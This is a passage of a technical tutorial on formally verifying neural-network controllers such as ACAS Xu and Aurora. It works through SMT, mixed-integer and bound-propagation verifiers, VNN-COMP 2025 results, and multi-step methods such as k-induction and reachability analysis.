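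One group of checks concerned local robustness. The template has two parameters, a point x̂ and a maximum disturbance size δ (called ε in the previous section). It requires that no disturbance of up to δ changes the advisory at x̂. Katz and colleagues checked several points, with several values of δ for each, and proved that at some of these points small disturbances leave the advisory unchanged.

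They also checked ten requirements about what the networks should advise. Four of these applied to many networks, so each produced dozens of cases.

| Requirement | Cases | Proven | Falsified | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
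| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Six requirements, each for a single network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The hours are totals for the cases that finished, about ten days in all. The 35 falsified cases in the second row were investigated and judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning when the intruder is far away. The requirement had seemed reasonable in English, but it was too strict for most of the networks Katz and colleagues applied it to.

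ACAS Xu is still a standard test for verifiers. In 2026, MathWorks added a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, to its software. The example covers all the ACAS Xu properties in the VNN-COMP benchmark.

### Which values are worth trying?

A parameter's range should normally include only values that can physically occur. Yang and colleagues used a latency ratio of 0.5 as an input in one of their robustness cases for Aurora, although this ratio can never be below 1. Reinfier falsified the property, and the network does behave that way, but no internet connection would give it that input. They later turned the same ratio into a parameter running from 0 to 5, so a fifth of the range was impossible. Impossible inputs are worth checking only if a faulty sensor or a software bug could produce them.

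A natural first value for the size of a disturbance is the accuracy of the measurements. Marzari and colleagues note that preconditions usually describe a neighbourhood of some typical state, to allow for sensor noise or errors in estimating the state. If a distance sensor is accurate to 2 centimetres, a proof that covers errors of up to 1 centimetre is not enough. Trying 4 and 8 centimetres as well shows how much the sensor could deteriorate before the guarantee fails.

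Laws and technical standards set other numbers, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. The list should include these exact values, even if they fall between evenly spaced ones. For the point x̂ in a robustness template, states recorded during real or simulated runs are a sensible choice because the policy is likely to meet similar states again.

Evenly spaced values suit a threshold whose rough size is known, but powers of ten are better when its order of magnitude is uncertain. To study which measurements affect Aurora most, Yang and colleagues used disturbances of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They applied these to each of three measurements at four inputs, which combined latency ratios of 1 and 2 with sending ratios of 1 and 2. This made 48 combinations.

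A regular grid makes it easy to compare neighbouring cases, but it uses few distinct values of each parameter. With three parameters and 1,000 cases, a grid includes only ten values of each. A random sample of the same size includes about 1,000 values of each, so it is more likely to reveal a failure confined to a narrow range of one parameter. Random sampling also gives an estimate of the share of combinations for which the property holds. But it leaves irregular gaps, which makes it a poor basis for a claim about the whole range.

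### What happens between the grid points?

A proof for one value of a parameter does not generally cover the next value, however close it is. The tent-shaped policy N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) shows how this can go wrong. Take the template

∀x: |x − c| ≤ 0.1 ⇒ N(x) ≤ 1.9

and fill in c = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. A verifier would prove all four cases. Yet the policy exceeds 1.9 everywhere between x = 0.95 and x = 1.1, and the case c = 1 is false. The four proofs cover only 40% of the interval from 0 to 2, and the violations lie in a gap.

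A coarse grid can miss values where a property holds as well as values where it fails. For their robustness templates, Yang and colleagues found that Aurora satisfied the property in a central zone and violated it on both sides. A grid with no points in that zone could wrongly suggest that the property always fails.

One remedy is to choose cases whose preconditions touch. With c = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9, ten intervals of width 0.2 cover everything from 0 to 2. Eight of the cases are true, and the two on either side of x = 1 are false. The engineer therefore has a proof for every x from 0 to 0.8 and from 1.2 to 2, and knows to look more closely at the range in between. However, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each of Aurora's thirty inputs in half would give 2³⁰ cases, about a billion.

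A proof that holds with a margin also covers part of the gap. For c = 0.75, the highest output is N(0.85) = 1.7, which is 0.2 below the limit. The tent's slope is never steeper than 2, so the bound holds for at least another 0.1 of x, up to x = 0.95, which is exactly where the violations begin. In general, if a case holds with a margin m and the output changes by at most L per unit of input, the bound also holds up to m/L beyond the edge of the case. To use this, the engineer needs a proven value for L and a verifier that returns the bound it found as well as the verdict.

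For some parameters, a proof for one value also covers others. If Aurora slows down whenever the sending ratio is at least 2, it also does so whenever the ratio is at least 5, since the second set of inputs is part of the first. A proof of local robustness for δ = 0.1 also covers every smaller δ at the same point, but it does not establish robustness at any other point. A study like that of Katz and colleagues can therefore reuse a proof for smaller values of δ, but not for other choices of x̂.

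One counterexample can also refute several cases. In the tent template, x = 1 refutes every case with c between 0.9 and 1.1. It is therefore worth running the network on known counterexamples before starting the verifier on a new case. If one of them satisfies the new precondition and breaks the new postcondition, the case is false.

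## How does a verifier decide one concrete case?

If no known counterexample refutes a concrete case, the verifier has to find a new one or prove that none exists. The ReLUs make this hard. Without them, the verifier could calculate the largest and smallest outputs with simple arithmetic. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of these states.

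Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid going through all the combinations. Zangooei and colleagues distinguish three main families and used one tool from each: Marabou, which solves satisfiability problems, Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, and α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The tent-shaped policy N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) is small enough to follow all three by hand. Take the case

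∀x: 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 ⇒ N(x) ≥ −0.5.

It is true, because N stays between 0 and 2 on this interval.

### Satisfiability: look for a violation

A satisfiability solver looks for values that meet a list of constraints. To use one, the verifier keeps the precondition and negates the postcondition, so that any solution is a counterexample. With h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs and y for the action, the list is

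0 ≤ x ≤ 2, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = 2h₁ − 3h₂, y < −0.5.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of states. Since x is never negative here, h₁ always equals x, which leaves two:

- If ReLU(x − 1) is inactive, x lies between 0 and 1 and y = 2x. For y to be below −0.5, x would have to be below −0.25, which is impossible.
- If ReLU(x − 1) is active, x lies between 1 and 2 and y = 2x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − x. For y to be below −0.5, x would have to be above 3.5, which is also impossible.

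The constraints have no solution, so the verdict is "proven". For the false property N(x) ≤ 1.5, the solver would search for y > 1.5 instead. When ReLU(x − 1) is inactive, any x above 0.75 satisfies this, for example x = 0.8, with N(0.8) = 1.6. The solver can stop there without checking the other combination.

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, handles these quickly. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues developed for ACAS Xu, delays splitting on ReLUs instead of running simplex on every combination of states. It first ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output and finds values that satisfy all the other constraints. In the example, it might start with x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives y = −1.5. But h₂ should be ReLU(−1) = 0. Correcting h₂ raises y to 0, which violates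 y < −0.5, so another value has to change. Reluplex keeps making such repairs and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it several times, so in a large network it can avoid splitting on many ReLUs.

Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou's current search procedure adds up how far each ReLU's output is from the correct value and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou can also divide a case into independent parts and work on them in parallel. Both tools use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a branch of satisfiability solving that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables.

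### Mixed-integer programming: let a variable choose the state

A mixed-integer program is a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. For a neural network, the whole-number variables are binary and indicate whether each ReLU is active.

Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. With a binary variable δ, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is not, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

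h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·δ

h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third line forces h to 0, and the second then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second gives h = z. In each case, the other upper limit is too loose to constrain h.

For ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 2], the input lies between −1 and 1, so the last two inequalities become h₂ ≤ δ and h₂ ≤ x − δ. ReLU(x) needs no binary variable because it is always active. The solver then minimises y = 2x − 3h₂. With δ = 0 the minimum is 0, at x = 0, and with δ = 1 it is 1, at x = 2. The overall minimum is 0, so N(x) ≥ −0.5 holds.

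Besides the verdict, this answer gives the margin, 0.5, and settles the property N(x) ≥ c for every value of c. A solver that only has to return a verdict can stop as soon as it has shown that the minimum is at least −0.5.

To avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones, Gurobi and similar solvers normally start by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This cannot raise the minimum, so if the relaxed minimum is high enough, the true one is too. In the example, h₂ is at most δ and at most x − δ, so it is at most x/2. Therefore y ≥ 2x − 3x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and the proof is complete without fixing δ at 0 or 1. If the relaxed minimum had been too low, the solver would have tried δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately.

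Whether this shortcut works depends on how tight l and u are. Suppose the bounds on the input of ReLU(x − 1) were l = −10 and u = 10. The four inequalities would still be correct, but the relaxed program would allow x = 0, δ = 0.45 and h₂ = 4.5, and its minimum would fall from 0 to −13.5. Zangooei and colleagues therefore compute bounds on every ReLU's input before giving a problem to Gurobi. This also identifies the ReLUs that never change state, which need no binary variable.

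### Bound propagation: compute a range that is too wide

Bound propagation works forwards from the range of the inputs to a range for the output. The simplest version uses intervals. Take the output 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) with x in [0, 2]. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the output is therefore 2·0 − 3·1 = −3, and the upper bound is 2·2 − 3·0 = 4.

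The true range is 0 to 2. The interval calculation gives a wider one because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. An output of −3 would need x to be 0, so that ReLU(x) = 0, and also 2, so that ReLU(x − 1) = 1.

Such a range is called an over-approximation. If it contains no unsafe outputs, the property holds, but a partial overlap is inconclusive. This case is inconclusive because outputs below −0.5 are unsafe and the computed range goes down to −3.

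An over-approximation can refute a property by itself only if every output in it is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues define a violation this way for methods based on over-approximation, but the definition leaves out many real violations. For example, N(x) ≤ 1.5 is false on [0, 2], yet even the exact output range, 0 to 2, is partly safe. To refute such a property, the verifier has to find a counterexample or a smaller part of the input range on which every output is unsafe. On [0.95, 1.05], the interval bounds on N are 1.75 and 2.1, so every input there is a counterexample.

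### Branch and bound

When the range is too wide, the verifier can split the inputs into parts and bound the output on each. It sets aside the parts that it has decided and splits the others again. This is branch and bound, and with plain intervals it proves N(x) ≥ −0.5 as follows:

| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −3 to 4 | undecided, so split |
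| [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | proven |
| [1, 2] | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 4 | undecided, so split |
| [1, 1.5] | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 | proven |
| [1.5, 2] | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 2.5 | proven |

The three proven parts, [0, 1], [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2], cover the whole interval, so the property holds on all of it.

The verifier must do more work as the limit approaches the true extreme. To prove N(x) ≤ 2.01, the part that begins at x = 1 must be no wider than 0.005, because the interval calculation gives an upper bound of 2 + 2w on [1, 1 + w]. This bound exceeds 2 for every positive w, so intervals can never prove N(x) ≤ 2, however often the verifier splits, even though the property is true.

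### Linear relaxation

Intervals discard the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. A linear relaxation keeps it, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. If the input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes below the bend. For ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 2], the lines are α(x − 1) and x/2.

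N subtracts three times ReLU(x − 1), so the upper line gives a lower bound on N:

N(x) ≥ 2x − 3x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0.

One calculation replaces the five rows of the table and gives an exact bound. The relaxed mixed-integer program gave the same bound, because letting δ vary between 0 and 1 produces the same upper line.

For an upper bound on N, the verifier uses the lower line and has to choose a slope:

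N(x) ≤ 2x − 3α(x − 1).

With α = 0, this is 2x, which reaches 4. With α = 1, it is 3 − x, which reaches 3. With α = 2/3, the terms in x cancel and leave 2, the true maximum. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts step by step to make the bounds as tight as it can.

Other tools use different shapes, such as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, which also preserves some of the dependence on x. A standard version bounds N between 0 and 2.5 on [0, 2], which is tighter than the interval bound but not exact.

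In networks with several layers, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, so the verifier usually still has to split. It can split on the state of a ReLU as well as on the range of an input. Take the branch in which ReLU(x − 1) is active, where N(x) = 3 − x. Over the original interval, the maximum of 3 − x is 3, at x = 0, but ReLU(x − 1) is not active there. To make use of the condition x − 1 ≥ 0, the verifier adds a multiple of it to the bound:

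N(x) ≤ 3 − x + β(x − 1), with β ≥ 0.

The added term is never negative in this branch, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1, the bound equals 2 everywhere. In the other branch, where N(x) = 2x and 1 − x ≥ 0, adding 2(1 − x) also gives 2. These multipliers are the β in α,β-CROWN.

Splitting on ReLUs is guaranteed to end, because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and a linear programming solver can find its exact minimum and maximum outputs. Marzari and colleagues note that some bound-propagation tools are complete only if they split exhaustively or call such a solver. Splitting on inputs has no such guarantee, but it can be quicker. Zangooei and colleagues found that it worked better than splitting on ReLUs for their properties.

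A linear bound can also show which inputs need no further checking. For N(x) ≤ 1.5, the upper bound 2x proves the property for every x up to 0.75, and the upper bound 3 − x proves it for every x from 1.5 upwards. Only the inputs between 0.75 and 1.5 remain, and in this example they are all counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gained a technique of this kind in 2025. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the technique can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when they verify the stability of neural controllers.

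### When the output is a choice of action

The tent-shaped policy outputs a quantity, so negating its postcondition gives a single inequality. A policy with a few discrete actions chooses the action with the largest output. This choice is not a linear constraint, but once the property specifies a particular action, it becomes a list of comparisons between that action's output and each of the others.

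Let yⱼ be the output for action j. The policy can choose action a only if yₐ is at least as large as every other output. A counterexample to "the chosen action is never a" is therefore an input that satisfies P and

yₐ ≥ yⱼ for every j other than a.

For the robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the verifier looks for sensor readings with y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂, where y₀ is the output for "forward". If there are none, the robot never drives forward in that situation. This encoding counts ties as violations, which is the cautious choice when the engineer doesn't know how the software breaks them. For ACAS Xu, which chooses the action with the lowest score, the inequalities are reversed.

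The requirement "the chosen action is always a" needs more searches. It fails if any other output reaches yₐ, so its negation joins the comparisons with "or" instead of "and". With five possible actions, the verifier can run four searches, each with one inequality, and all four must find no counterexample.

A tool that propagates bounds should bound the difference between two outputs, not each output separately. Suppose one action scores N(x) and another scores N(x) + 1. On [0, 2], their ranges are 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, which overlap, so separate bounds cannot show which action scores higher. But the difference is always 1. A tool can prove "never a" on part of the input range by showing that one rival action scores higher than a throughout that part. Different rivals may score higher in different parts, and branch and bound can split the range accordingly.

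### How do the tools compare?

Marzari and colleagues compared running times on policies with discrete actions. All the policies were fully connected ReLU networks, and the properties concerned the robustness of a single decision to sensor noise. The tasks included cart-pole, LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Dubins rejoin (bringing an aircraft back into formation).

On one ACAS Xu property, many of the tools took similar amounts of time, but their times differed more on the reinforcement learning tasks. On those tasks, tools based on bound propagation outperformed the exact solvers, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well as the number of cases grew. The comparison plots total time against the number of cases decided, which is the relevant measure when a template is filled in with hundreds of values.

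The survey also compares tools that look for all the counterexamples instead of one. For N(x) ≤ 1.5, such a tool would return the interval from 0.75 to 1.5. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of VCAS, a controller that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in under 13 seconds:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
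|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP uses bound propagation and made no errors in these tests. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe rely partly on sampling, and their error rates were between 0.02% and 0.5%. Their results are accurate enough to show an engineer where a policy goes wrong, but they do not prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

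VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, ranked seven tools in 2025. On each of the 16 benchmarks in the main track, the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportionate share, so the maximum was 1,600. No benchmark was devoted to reinforcement learning, but three are close to it. The table shows how many cases each tool decided correctly.

| Tool | Overall score | ACAS Xu (186 cases) | nn4sys (194) | cersyve (12) |
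|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 186 | 194 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 186 | 120 | 10 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 185 | 40 | 8 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 183 | – | 11, and 1 wrong |
| NNV | 796.4 | 110 | 17 | 3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 186 | 22 | – |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 161, and 1 wrong | 107 | 6 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer separates the best tools. Katz and colleagues needed about ten days for the cases they completed. In 2025, three tools decided all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and one of them, nnenum, did so without a graphics processor.

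The nn4sys benchmark is closer to Aurora. Six of its twelve networks set the bitrate for streamed video, and the other six perform database tasks. The properties include monotonicity. The results combine both kinds of network, so a tool's total may be a poor guide to how it handles the video controllers.

In cersyve, each network combines a control policy, a model of the system and a safety certificate, which is a learned function meant to show that the system stays within safe states. The verifier has to check the certificate over the whole state space. CORA decided 11 of the 12 cases correctly, but the penalty for its one wrong answer took its total score below zero.

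A fourth relevant benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, was in a separate track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted for. It contains 80 cases about the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. α,β-CROWN decided all of them, and no other tool has a result.

α,β-CROWN is clearly the strongest general choice on these figures, though its lead on controllers is probably somewhat overstated. Its own team proposed LSNC-ReLU and, with collaborators, nn4sys, the two benchmarks on which it was furthest ahead. On cersyve, which came from another group, it was still first but by less.

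SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds and may answer "proven" if none violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, so its figures should be read differently from the other tools'. Across the main track, it gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with five for NeuralSAT, two for CORA and none for the other four. The organisers also found that rounding can make a counterexample valid on one computer but not another.

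The three families increasingly overlap. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT combines over-approximation with a technique from satisfiability solving. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records that combination and skips every later one that contains it. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the leading tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors that handle many parts of a problem at once.

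Marzari and colleagues recommend satisfiability solvers for debugging because they return concrete counterexamples. The competition offers only limited support for this advice. α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples in the main track, 1,082, compared with 1,055 for NeuralSAT. But Marabou was not ranked, so the results do not show how it would have done.

### Which verifiers does Reinfier use?

Yang and colleagues connected Reinfier to the existing tools Marabou, DNNV and Verisig. DNNV is a common interface for running several other verifiers, and Verisig computes which states a system can reach while a neural network controls it.

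Yang and colleagues say they use more than one verifier because a verifier can make errors, as the wrong answers in the competition show. A second verifier helps most when it works differently from the first. If Marabou and a bound-propagation tool both prove a case, the verdict is wrong only if bugs affect two unrelated methods.

Agreement between verifiers does not show that the property was written correctly. A second verifier would not have revealed the encoding mistake in Eliyahu and colleagues' work on Aurora, because it would have checked the same faulty formula.

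## How are properties that span many steps checked?

The methods described so far check a single decision. To check a sequence of decisions, an engineer also needs a transition model, which specifies which states can follow each state and action.

Suppose the tent-shaped policy N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) controls a system that moves by

x′ = x − 0.25·N(x).

For x between 0 and 1, N(x) = 2x, so x′ = 0.5x and the state halves at every step. For x above 1, N(x) = 3 − x, so x′ = 1.25x − 0.75. A system at x = 3 stays there, because N(3) = 0. From any other x above 1, the distance from 3 grows by a quarter at each step. A system that starts just below 3 therefore falls towards 0, and one that starts above 3 increases without limit.

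Transition models for real systems are often less precise. No equation predicts how the internet will respond to a higher sending rate, so the model for Aurora only shifts the history by one place and allows any new measurements within the state bounds. A proof then covers every possible response, but a counterexample may depend on a response that would never occur. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and a proof does not apply to a system that behaves differently from its model.

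### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking turns a question about k decisions into a question about one larger network. The tool makes k copies of the policy, with inputs x₀ to xₖ₋₁, and links them through the transition condition T. It then asks an ordinary verifier for a run that satisfies all of the following:

- I(x₀)
- S(xᵢ) and C(xᵢ) for every i from 0 to k − 1
- T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i from 0 to k − 2
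- not Q(N(xᵢ)) for at least one i.

As before, I is the initial condition, S the state bounds and C any extra conditions. If no such run exists, the property holds for the first k decisions. If the verifier finds one, it is a counterexample that shows every state leading to the failure. Yang and colleagues start at k = 1 and increase k, so Reinfier looks for short counterexamples first.

The query grows quickly with the number of steps. Aurora's network has 48 ReLUs, so five copies have 240. The five copies also have 150 inputs in total, but consecutive histories overlap, so these inputs contain only 42 separate measurements: 30 at the first decision and three new ones at each of the next four. Amir and colleagues narrow the search by adding constraints to the query that set the overlapping inputs equal.

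A proof up to k covers only the first k decisions. Suppose the example system can start anywhere in [0, 3.1], with state bounds of 0 to 10, and must satisfy N(x) ≥ −1, which fails when x is above 4. The worst run starts at 3.1 and reaches 3 + 0.1·1.25ᵗ after t steps. Its eleventh action is −0.93 and its twelfth is −1.16, so the verdict is "proven" for every k up to 11 and "falsified" from 12 onwards. An engineer who stopped at k = 10 would have a correct proof but wouldn't know that the twelfth action can violate the requirement.

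### k-induction

Induction can extend a proof to runs of any length. The base case is bounded model checking: the first k decisions of every run are good. The inductive step then shows that k good decisions in a row always lead to another good one:

∀x₀, …, xₖ: (S(xᵢ) and C(xᵢ) for every i up to k, and T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) and Q(N(xᵢ)) for every i up to k − 1) ⇒ Q(N(xₖ)).

The inductive step, which checks that k good decisions in a row are always followed by another, needs k + 1 copies of the network. It leaves out the initial condition because the k decisions may come from anywhere in a run. If the base case also holds, the (k + 1)th decision is good, and so is every later one.

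Take the requirement N(x) ≤ 1.9, which fails only for x between 0.95 and 1.1. Let the system start in [0, 0.9], with state bounds of 0 to 2. (No state in this range leads outside it.) The requirement always holds, because from such a start the state only halves. But the inductive step ignores the start, and the verifier can find the run

1.976 → 1.72 → 1.4 → 1.

The first three states satisfy the requirement and the fourth breaks it, so the inductive step fails for k = 1, 2 and 3. This run does not refute the property, because it does not begin at a permitted start. For k = 4, a similar run would have to begin above 2.16, outside the state bounds, so the step succeeds and the property holds for ever. With state bounds of 0 to 3, no k would be enough, because a run that begins just below 3 can take arbitrarily long to fall to 1.

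Amir and colleagues built this method into a tool, whiRL 2.0. Its predecessor, whiRL 1.0, relied on bounded model checking and could prove little about long runs. The new tool alternates between the two methods, raising k until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. A user can also tell it to ignore some inputs, which may then take any value. Proofs remain valid after this simplification, but a counterexample may be spurious because it can rely on input values that the real system would never produce.

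With k = 1, whiRL 2.0 took about 20 minutes to prove that Pensieve, the video controller, avoids the highest resolution in poor conditions. The proof assumes that the last eight video segments all took the same time to download, and it covers only download times from 4 to 15 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds.

### Runs that repeat

Liveness properties need a different search, because a good action may still come after any finite run of bad ones. To refute such a property, a tool can search for a loop of bad actions, as Eliyahu and colleagues do. The bounded model checking query then requires two states to be equal and every action between them to be bad.

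For Aurora, the shortest loop is a single state. If all ten entries for each statistic are identical, dropping the oldest and adding another identical one leaves the history unchanged. One constant history that triggers a bad action therefore refutes the property, and an engineer can search for it with a single copy of the network.

To prove a liveness property, Amir and colleagues search for k bad decisions in a row, starting from any state:

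T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i from 1 to k − 1, and not Good(N(xᵢ)) for every i from 1 to k.

If there is no such sequence, any k successive decisions include at least one good one. This guarantee is stronger than "eventually" because it sets a deadline. They used this method to prove that Aurora raises its rate if excellent conditions persist (k = 2, proved in a few seconds) and lowers it if poor conditions persist (k = 5, proved in about 4.5 hours).

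Both searches can fail on the same property. Suppose the example system starts at x = 0.5 and the property is that its action eventually reaches 1.5. The property is false, because the actions are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The search for a counterexample finds no loop because the state never repeats exactly, and the search for a proof fails because there are sequences of every length in which the action stays below 1.5.

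### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that no transition leaves. If it contains every starting state and no bad state, the system is safe for ever. The check involves only one step, and therefore only one copy of the network:

∀x: x in R ⇒ x′ in R.

In the example system, the interval R = [0, b] is an invariant for every b up to 3 and for none above it. If b is at most 1, the next state is 0.5x, which lies between 0 and b/2. If b is larger, the highest next state comes from x = b and equals 1.25b − 0.75, which is above b only if b is above 3. With b = 3.2, for example, x = 3.2 leads to 3.25, which is outside R.

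If the system starts in [0, 2] and only states above 2.5 are dangerous, any b from 2 to 2.5 proves the system safe. An invariant also gives a proof in the case where k-induction failed for every k. The interval [0, 0.9] is an invariant, and N(x) is at most 1.8 on it, so a system that starts there always satisfies N(x) ≤ 1.9.

Finding a suitable set is the hard part. No algorithm can do this for every system, and even good heuristics often fail. When the shape of the set is known and only one number is missing, a binary search may be enough. The search starts with a value of b that works, such as 2, and one that fails, such as 4, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. Here b = 3 works, while 3.5, 3.25, 3.125 and 3.0625 fail, so five checks place the limit between 3 and 3.0625. The search relies on the result changing only once as b increases. That is true in this example but not in general, because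 a larger b admits more starting states and also permits more next states.

whiRL 2.0 runs a similar search semi-automatically. The user chooses an output condition and the inputs or outputs whose bounds may move, and the tool calls the Marabou verifier for each candidate. Amir and colleagues used it for two searches on Aurora:

- With excellent network conditions fixed, it looks for a limit on how sharply Aurora can cut its rate. The user sets the precision.
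- With low latency fixed, it looks for a sending ratio above which Aurora always slows down, up to a maximum that the user chooses.

Each search took a few seconds. The second search stops once the bounds on the threshold are at most 1 apart, which is coarse because a ratio of 2 already counts as high packet loss.

Amir and colleagues call the resulting ranges invariants, but neither search involves a transition. The ranges describe what Aurora does at one decision if its history lies inside them, but they do not show that the history will stay inside. To prove that for the example system, the verifier had to check x′ as well as N(x).

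An interval is often too simple to describe the safe set of a system with several state variables. Engineers can instead train a second network to describe it, as with the certificates in the cersyve benchmark. Marzari and colleagues caution that this second network must then be verified too.

### Reachability analysis

If nobody can guess an invariant, a tool can compute which states the system might reach. It starts with the set of initial states X₀ and computes a set X₁ that contains every possible next state, then X₂ from X₁, and so on. If none of the sets up to Xₖ contains a bad state, the system is safe for k steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to do this with bound propagation, by treating the policy and the transition model as a single computation and bounding its outputs at each step.

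The computed sets usually contain states that the system cannot reach, and each later step must also account for them. Suppose the example system starts in [0, 1], and a tool bounds x and N(x) separately before subtracting. At the first step, x lies between 0 and 1 and 0.25·N(x) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the tool computes a range of −0.5 to 1 for x′.

| Steps | Computed range | True range |
|---|---|---|
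| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 10 | −5 to 1 | 0 to 0.001 |

The bounds on N(x) in this calculation are exact at every step. The error arises because the tool does not account for the fact that the policy takes large actions only when x is large. A tool that keeps the formula x′ = 0.5x computes the true range.

With several state variables, the shape of the sets also causes overestimates. If a tool encloses a square that has turned by 45 degrees in an upright box, the box has twice the square's area. If this happens at every step, the area is 1,024 times too large after ten steps. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues blame it for rapidly compounding errors in early attempts to combine network analysis with models of physical systems.

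*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) uses Taylor models to limit both kinds of error. A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error, so it retains most of the dependence between state and action. Verisig 2.0 handles networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions instead of ReLUs and computes a Taylor model for every unit. Before enclosing a set in a box, it rotates the set to line up with the axes. When the error interval exceeds 1% of the total range, the tool replaces the set with a slightly larger one that has no error term, which slows the growth of errors in later steps.

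Verisig 2.0 and the original Verisig were tested on 17 combinations of task and network. In most, the property to prove was that the system reaches a goal region from every starting state. Verisig 2.0 proved the property for 16 combinations and the original for 11. Two other tools, ReachNN* and NNV, were run on 13 of the combinations. ReachNN* proved nine and NNV proved none. On a small racing car with 21 distance readings, Verisig 2.0 took under an hour and the original took more than 14 hours. However, the starting regions were small. In the cruise-control task, for example, the leading car's initial speed varied only from 32 to 32.05.

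Errors also arise when a tool uses different kinds of sets for the network and the physical system. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe warn that each conversion between them loses information about dependence, and that the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses bound propagation for the policy and Taylor models for the physical system, but expresses both results as Taylor models.

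Another remedy is to analyse several steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete reachability, which computes one set after another, from symbolic reachability, which keeps the steps linked in one larger problem. The symbolic approach loses less information, but it soon becomes too slow for large networks when it uses mixed-integer programming.

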